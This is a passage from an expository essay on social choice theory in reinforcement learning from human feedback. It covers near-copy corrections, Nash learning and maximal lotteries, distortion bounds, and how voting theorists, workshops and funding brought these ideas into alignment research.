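The scores now rank responses by their weighted share of wins. In the example with A and B, suppose A has a weight of one half, B and its copy have a quarter each, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win. If annotators split evenly between B and its copy, A's weighted share is 0.55 and B's is 0.45, the same as before the copy was added.

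But if everyone ranks B above its copy, B's share is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.575, and B still wins. The guarantee does not cover this case, because Procaccia and colleagues assume that annotators choose partly at random and value similar responses almost equally, so that near-copies divide them almost evenly. Voting theory defines clones more broadly, as options that every voter ranks next to each other, even when all voters put the same one first. The weighted method works better for paraphrases that people can hardly tell apart than for a response and a copy with an obvious typo.

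The correction also depends on how the developer measures similarity. "The minister took the money" and "the minister never took the money" share most of their words but are opposite answers. A measure that puts them close together would reduce the weight of both as though they were duplicates. Halpern and colleagues point out that, with this method, the developer has to specify when two responses count as close instead of finding duplicates.

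To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. When they added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest average reward under the standard method changed from romance to art. The averages hardly changed under the weighted method. However, the annotators were simulated and the descriptions fell into unusually clear categories. Procaccia and colleagues leave open how often near-copies cause trouble in real data.

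### Nash learning and the maximal lottery

A second line of research drops the single score. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, a preference model takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Because it compares responses in pairs, it can represent a cycle. Training is a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the chance that people prefer its answer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that no other model would beat on average. In practice, the model trains against versions of itself. Gokul Swamy and colleagues published a related method in 2024.

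For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Write M(y, z) for the number of voters who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every lottery q,

sum of p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) over all y and z ≥ 0.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists. If one response beats every other, all the probability goes to it.

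The 23 voters have no such response. A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The lottery sets the probabilities so that each response would break even as a challenger. A would beat B by 1 and lose to C by 7, so B must be seven times as likely as C. B would beat C by 3 and lose to A by 1, so A must be three times as likely as C. This gives probabilities of 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C, and C also breaks even. Standard RLHF gives a very different result, shown here for three responses that start out equally likely.

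| Response | Maximal lottery | Standard RLHF at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 3% |
| B | 64% | 35% |
| C | 9% | 62% |

The Borda winner, C, now comes last. The lottery also lacks the monotonicity of fitted scores. If one of the four voters with the ranking ACB moves C to the top, C's lead over A grows from 7 to 9 and the other margins stay the same. The lottery becomes A 3/13, B 9/13 and C 1/13. C's probability falls from 9 to 8 per cent despite its added support, so a voter who understood the lottery could help C by ranking it lower. The fall occurs because the lottery has to give B a higher probability to offset C's larger lead over A.

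Maximal lotteries also have an advantage over the Borda count in that exact copies don't affect them. In the example with the near-copy of B, A beats both versions, so it keeps all the probability. A near-copy can still upset a tie. If A and B are exactly level and a new version of B is very slightly better than both, the new version gets all the probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy the main conditions of Arrow's theorem in a form adapted to lotteries. They also report controlled experiments in which language models trained this way followed majorities and handled cycles better than models trained with standard RLHF.

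If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, the maximal lottery gives that answer every time. Random dictatorship, which Feffer and colleagues considered for the Moral Machine, would instead choose in proportion to opinion and give the other answer 49 per cent of the time. The maximal lottery mixes answers when the majorities form a cycle, but when they don't, a large minority can get nothing.

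Germain Kreweras described the lottery in 1965, decades before anyone used it to train a language model. Peter Fishburn, co-author of the book on approval voting, developed its theory in 1984. Halpern and colleagues list two later rediscoveries, called the "game theory method" in voting and the "von Neumann winner" in research on learning from repeated comparisons. The proposals of 2016 to 2018 did not draw on this theory. The Moral Machine system would not have needed the lottery, since its merged model cannot produce a cycle.

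Nash learning in practice does not aim at the exact lottery. Like RLHF, it includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If KL measures how far a model has drifted, the first model's payoff becomes

P(first preferred to second) − τ · KL(first) + τ · KL(second),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has a single equilibrium, which lies closer to the starting model the larger τ is. A chatbot trained this way therefore answers partly as the public's majorities would have it and partly as its earlier training inclined it.

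### Distortion

Maximal lotteries satisfy some axioms and fail others, so a list of axioms does not settle whether they serve people better than standard RLHF. Distortion, a measure that social choice theorists had developed for elections, gives a different test. It compares the highest average utility that any policy could provide with the average utility of the policy actually chosen:

distortion = best possible average utility / average utility of the chosen policy.

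The true utilities are unknown, so theorists take the worst case over all utilities that would produce the same comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people might have been five times better off with the best choice.

In 2025 Paul Gölz and colleagues calculated distortion for RLHF and Nash learning. They assumed that every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the gap between two utilities multiplied by a number η that measures how decisive annotators are. At η = 10, a gap of 0.1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance. Halpern and colleagues report these bounds for large η, when each annotator makes one comparison and training has no drift penalty:

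| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
| Standard RLHF | At least about η, and at most proportional to η² |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible worst case with this kind of data, while RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad.

An example with two answers shows where η/2 comes from. Let η = 10, and let one answer about a medicine include a warning that the other leaves out. The answer with the warning has utility 1 for the 10 per cent of users at risk and 0 for everyone else. The shorter answer has utility 0.023 for the other 90 per cent and 0 for those at risk. Users at risk almost always choose the answer with the warning. The others choose the shorter answer only 56 per cent of the time, but there are so many of them that it wins 50.2 per cent of all comparisons. Its average utility is 0.9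 × 0.023 = 0.021, against 0.1 for the answer with the warning, so the distortion is about 4.8.

Both methods leave the warning out, because with two responses they follow the majority. With three or more, they can differ. Under Borda, a response can come first because it easily beats poor answers. The maximal lottery gives no probability to a response that loses on average to responses drawn from the lottery.

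With the drift penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee when compared with the best policy that has moved no further from the starting model. This comparison is reasonable because a developer who imposes the penalty has already decided to stay near that model. But the guarantee concerns the worst case, and a method with a better worst case may do no better on typical prompts. The guarantee also requires comparing utilities between people, which Arrow rejected.

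### Does standard RLHF work well enough?

One can accept every theorem above and still use standard RLHF because it works. Halpern and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that methods that treat annotators as interchangeable have succeeded on tasks where people largely agree. This is expected, because when everyone ranks the responses alike, the Borda count and the maximal lottery choose the same winner, and majorities cannot form a cycle. The Economics survey's simulation also gives this defence some support, since the rule with better axiomatic properties chose a top response that was no better for the worse-off group.

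The theoretical papers do little to contradict this defence. The failure Ge and colleagues describe involves responses that differ very slightly, Procaccia and colleagues do not claim that harmful clones are common, and the distortion bounds describe worst cases. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably spend it on more careful annotators before changing the voting rule.

But success on agreed tasks is weak evidence about contested ones. A chatbot can be excellent at summarising documents and still follow the wrong group on abortion or immigration, and an average score over all prompts would hardly show the problem. The violations of majority preference are also more common than reversals of a unanimous choice. In the 2020 paper's random data, they occurred in about one in six cases with only three options.

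A direct test would be to train two chatbots on the same comparisons, one with standard RLHF and one with Nash learning, using equally strong drift penalties. People who disagree about the subject would then judge the answers, and researchers would report each group's results separately. If each group were equally satisfied with both chatbots, researchers could choose the cheaper method.

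## How the ideas travelled: authors, meetings and citations

Ariel Procaccia carried ideas from early social choice proposals into RLHF research: he helped build the Moral Machine system and later helped test reward learning against voting axioms. When an early author did not go on to work on RLHF, later researchers could learn of that author's ideas only by reading or hearing about them. Reference lists record some of these connections. Publication dates, stated motives and funding help test whether RLHF caused the later growth in research.

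### Four papers and seven early works

The table shows which of seven early works each of four later papers cites. The early works, in column order, are the 2016 proposal on ethical principles by Greene and colleagues, the 2017 Duke proposal, Baum's paper on standing, the Moral Machine system, Prasad's chapter, the kidney study and Eckersley's paper on impossibility theorems.

| Later paper | Version | Greene | Duke | Baum | Moral Machine | Prasad | Kidney | Eckersley |
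|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | Preprint, 25 October 2023 | not named | not named | not named | yes | not named | not named | not named |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Preprint, April 2024 copy | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Conitzer and colleagues | Conference paper, 2024 | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Halpern and colleagues | Survey, 2026 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

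"Not named" means that Mishra's text, which cites by number, does not mention the work. Other versions of these papers may have different references. The table leaves out *Collective Constitutional AI*, the 2022 DeepMind system for drafting consensus statements, the 2024 paper on axioms by Ge and colleagues, and papers with Stephen Casper, Rémi Munos or Jessica Dai as first author. It therefore cannot show how often the whole field cites the early work.

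The last two papers, the 2024 position paper and the 2026 survey, are the broadest overviews. The survey cites the position paper, but the two cite none of the same early work. There seems to be no agreed set of founding texts that writers on voting and AI are expected to cite.

Most of these citations are also made in passing. The position paper cites the kidney study and the Moral Machine system only as examples of how researchers recruited people to judge options. Only its citation of Greene and colleagues accompanies a proposal that resembles theirs. The survey cites the Duke proposal and Prasad's chapter among ten references for a definition of social choice theory. It cites Baum, along with two works that Iason Gabriel wrote or co-wrote, to support the point that alignment needs fair principles for including people's different values. None of this shows that the survey used a method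 from the three works. The survey also discloses that AI models helped with its concepts and writing, which makes a passing citation slightly weaker evidence of what its authors had read.

### What a missing citation means

Conitzer led both the Duke proposal and the position paper. The position paper cites nine other works that he wrote or helped to edit, as well as the Moral Machine paper, but not the Duke proposal. Similarly, Procaccia co-wrote both the Moral Machine paper and the 2026 survey. The survey cites fifteen works that he wrote or helped to edit, as well as the Duke proposal, but not the Moral Machine paper.

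Each must have known about his own paper, and Conitzer was still teaching his. His lecture slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, which refer to work from 2023, quote the 2017 suggestion that models of people's values could vote. They present the Moral Machine system and the later work on virtual democracy as following the same approach. They also quote a second 2017 paper, in which Conitzer and two Duke colleagues asked whose preferences should count, which voting rule to use, and how to remove bias and confusion from people's judgments. The position paper raises much the same questions about language models but does not cite that paper either.

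Siththaranjan and colleagues cite none of the seven works, but they may have known of at least one, the kidney study. Anand Siththaranjan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had recently co-written a paper with its lead author, Rachel Freedman, a 32-author review of RLHF's limitations (Casper et al., 2023). Co-authors on a paper that large may never discuss each other's work, so this doesn't prove that the kidney study came up, but it makes the missing citation poor evidence that they had never heard of it.

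Their link to voting theory came through other work. They cite a 2005 paper by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that treats common voting rules as statistical estimates. The kidney study placed its fitting method in the same tradition, which may explain why the two papers resemble each other. They also cite the first version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote. The Prasad in their references is Siddharth Prasad, not Mahendra Prasad. He wrote with Federico Echenique in 2019 about how a learning system can get honest answers from the people it questions.

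Mishra gives the clearest account of a path from the early systems to RLHF. The introduction starts with the question of how to teach norms to machines, describes the Moral Machine website and the 2018 voting system built on its data, and then turns to language models. This shows that at least one of the first writers on voting theory and RLHF knew the 2018 system and saw the new problem as a continuation of it. However, Mishra does not use the system's method. The argument rests on the work of Arrow and Sen, which Mishra could have used without knowing about the system.

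Procaccia helped to keep some early work visible by co-writing two papers that cite it, *Generative Social Choice* and the paper by Ge and colleagues. Prasad's chapter had no such advocate, but the related work section of *Representative Social Choice* groups it with Mishra's paper and the 2024 position paper as conceptual frameworks.

### People who worked in both periods

| Researcher | Up to 2020 | From 2023 |
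|---|---|---|
| Ariel Procaccia | Moral Machine system, virtual democracy, axioms for comparisons | *Generative Social Choice*, axioms for RLHF, near-copies, the 2026 survey |
| Vincent Conitzer | Duke proposal, kidney study | The 2024 position paper |
| Rachel Freedman | Kidney study | The review of RLHF's limitations, the 2024 position paper |
| Stuart Russell | Negotiable reinforcement learning, multi-principal assistance games | The 2024 position paper |
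| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Multi-principal assistance games | The review of RLHF's limitations, the Borda count result |

The proposals to let models of people vote came from within computational social choice. Procaccia and Conitzer were already prominent in the field, and both helped edit its standard handbook.

Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, the measure of how much welfare a voting rule can lose, in 2006, in work unrelated to AI ethics. Nearly twenty years later, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang applied it to RLHF and Nash learning. Gölz had by then worked with Procaccia on *Generative Social Choice*, so the idea reached RLHF through a short chain of collaborators.

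After the kidney study, Freedman moved into research on learning rewards from people, including a 2023 paper with Russell and others on selecting teachers in RLHF. She had therefore worked on both subjects before she co-wrote the position paper with Conitzer and Russell.

Several of these routes ran through the University of California, Berkeley. Prasad was a doctoral student there, Critch and Russell worked there on agents with several principals, and two of the Borda count paper's three authors were there in 2023. Tianyi Qiu wrote *Representative Social Choice* at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Freedman and Russell also worked. The Borda count paper cites neither Prasad nor the work on negotiable reinforcement learning, although all of this research came at least partly from Berkeley.

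### The Berkeley workshop

In December 2023, Berkeley hosted a workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety. Conitzer and colleagues say that their position paper grew out of it, and that a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, made the workshop possible. The Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, the C3.ai Digital Transformations Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also contributed.

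The paper's twelve authors included philosophers who study voting, a mathematician and AI safety researchers. Two others, Nathan Lambert and Hailey Schoelkopf, came from the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, organisations that build or study language models. Conitzer and Freedman had already worked together on the kidney study, Freedman and Russell had published together that year, and the philosophers Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit had written joint papers on voting theory. The workshop brought these smaller groups together and gave them a common list of problems.

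The workshop cannot have started the research on voting and language models, because *Generative Social Choice* appeared in September 2023 and Mishra's paper in October. The proof about the Borda count came out in the same month as the workshop. Two papers connecting RLHF with social choice followed in 2024, one by Dai and Eve Fleisig in April and one by Ge and colleagues in May. Their timing is consistent with some influence from the workshop, but Procaccia had been working on axioms for learned scores since 2020 and had reason to continue without it. Only the position paper can be confidently traced to the workshop.

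### Did RLHF cause the growth?

Voting theorists could have started work on RLHF by 2020, so its mathematics alone was apparently not enough to attract them. Anderson and colleagues had published the link between fitted scores and the Borda count in 2009. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference on machine learning accepted both the paper on training a language model to summarise from human comparisons and the paper by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia on axioms for comparisons. The two papers dealt with closely related fitting procedures. But the second was motivated by self-driving cars, kidneys and food donations, and its successor on language models came only in 2024.

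In between, developers began using RLHF more widely. OpenAI described InstructGPT in March 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Within about a year, several groups were writing about RLHF as a form of voting. Mishra wrote in October 2023 that real-world use of RLHF had "exploded in recent months", and Conitzer and colleagues open by calling it the primary strategy of leading AI companies for making language models more capable and controllable. The dates fit the view that RLHF's spread, more than its invention, drew theorists to it.

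The questions researchers chose are better evidence than the motives they stated, because researchers have good reason to connect their work to a popular product even if they would have done the same mathematics without it. Halpern and colleagues identify two features of alignment that classical social choice does not cover. A reward model must generalise from the responses, prompts and annotators in its data to new ones, and its scores matter only through the behaviour of the language model that developers train on them. An election, by contrast, has a fixed list of candidates and ends when somebody wins. If nobody had been training models this way, theorists would have had little reason to study how a voting rule behaves after reinforcement learning amplifies its scores.

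This explanation fits only part of the new research. The same survey distinguishes using social choice to improve AI from using AI to help groups decide, and *Generative Social Choice* mainly does the second. It addresses the problem of fixed ballots, which is much older than RLHF. Better language models made this research possible, regardless of whether the annotators who helped train them disagreed.

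### Theorists looking for applications

Voting theorists had been looking for new uses for their methods before RLHF became popular. Conitzer describes a project that began with a 2015 paper on setting exchange rates between social harms by vote. It asks, for example, how many gallons of gasoline do as much harm as producing one bag of landfill waste.

| | Gallons of gasoline per bag | Square metres of forest cleared per gallon | Square metres of forest cleared per bag |
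|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Second voter | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Third voter | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Median | 2 | 200 | 300 |

Each voter is consistent, since the first two numbers in a row multiply to give the third. The medians are inconsistent because 2 × 200 is 400, which is not the third median. Conitzer and his co-authors looked for the consistent set of rates closest to the voters' answers. If they measured closeness by subtraction, changing square metres to square centimetres could change the result. Comparing logarithms avoids this, because a rate that is double what it should be then counts as equally wrong in any unit. One best answer by that measure is 2, 200 and 400.

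Like the later research on RLHF, this work takes conflicting human judgments, shows that an obvious way of combining them fails, and uses axioms to choose a better one. The similarity makes it more plausible that the theorists would have found some application in AI even if language models had been trained differently. The 2024 position paper also argues that many researchers in computational social choice were well prepared to work on alignment, which gives them a reason to enter the subject and AI researchers a reason to welcome them. But the supply of theorists cannot explain the timing by itself, because they had held regular workshops since 2006.

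### Funding and the general growth of AI research

New funding is another possible cause, though no single funder supported all of this research. Open Philanthropy paid for the workshop and also supported Cassidy Laidlaw, who co-authored the Borda count result. Schmidt Sciences supported Hadfield-Menell, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and an initiative at the University of Chicago supported Mishra. OpenAI's 2023 grants included one to the *Generative Social Choice* project.

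Earlier researchers also had funding, including the grant recommended for Greene and colleagues' project. Later funding may have paid for more people and meetings, but acknowledgements do not show which papers would not have been written without it. Funding and RLHF are also not fully separate explanations, because OpenAI would have had less reason to pay for public input on chatbots without a popular chatbot of its own.

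The growth may also be part of a wider expansion of machine learning. One way to check is to compare it with the use of neural networks to design auctions, a neighbouring subject that does not depend on annotators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* traces this work back to 2017, two years before researchers first fine-tuned language models on human comparisons. One network decides who gets each item and another decides what everybody pays. Training raises the seller's expected revenue and penalises regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying about what an item is worth to them. If an honest bid leaves a bidder 3 dollars better off and the best false bid would leave them 5 dollars better off, the regret is 2 dollars.

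These auctions combine machine learning with a question from economic theory about conflicting interests, and researchers developed them without RLHF. Some of the growth in work on AI and collective decisions would therefore probably have happened even without RLHF. The review calls the combined literature on auctions, voting and alignment "rapidly growing" but gives no separate yearly counts for each.

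The survey's block of ten references gives a rough impression of the dates. Two are by Sen. Of the eight about AI, one dates from 2017, one from 2018, one from 2023, four from 2024 and one from 2025. None dates from 2019 to 2022, but the authors chose these works to introduce a subject, not to count papers. The block omits the 2019 work on virtual democracy, and the 2020 paper on axioms appears elsewhere in the survey.

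A better test would count papers each year on voting theory and RLHF, on learned auctions, and on machine learning as a whole. If the first group grew much faster than the other two after 2022, the field's general expansion could not explain all of its growth. The causes would still overlap, because RLHF may have caused some of that expansion. It helped make chatbots useful enough to attract the public, and their popularity brought money and researchers into AI.
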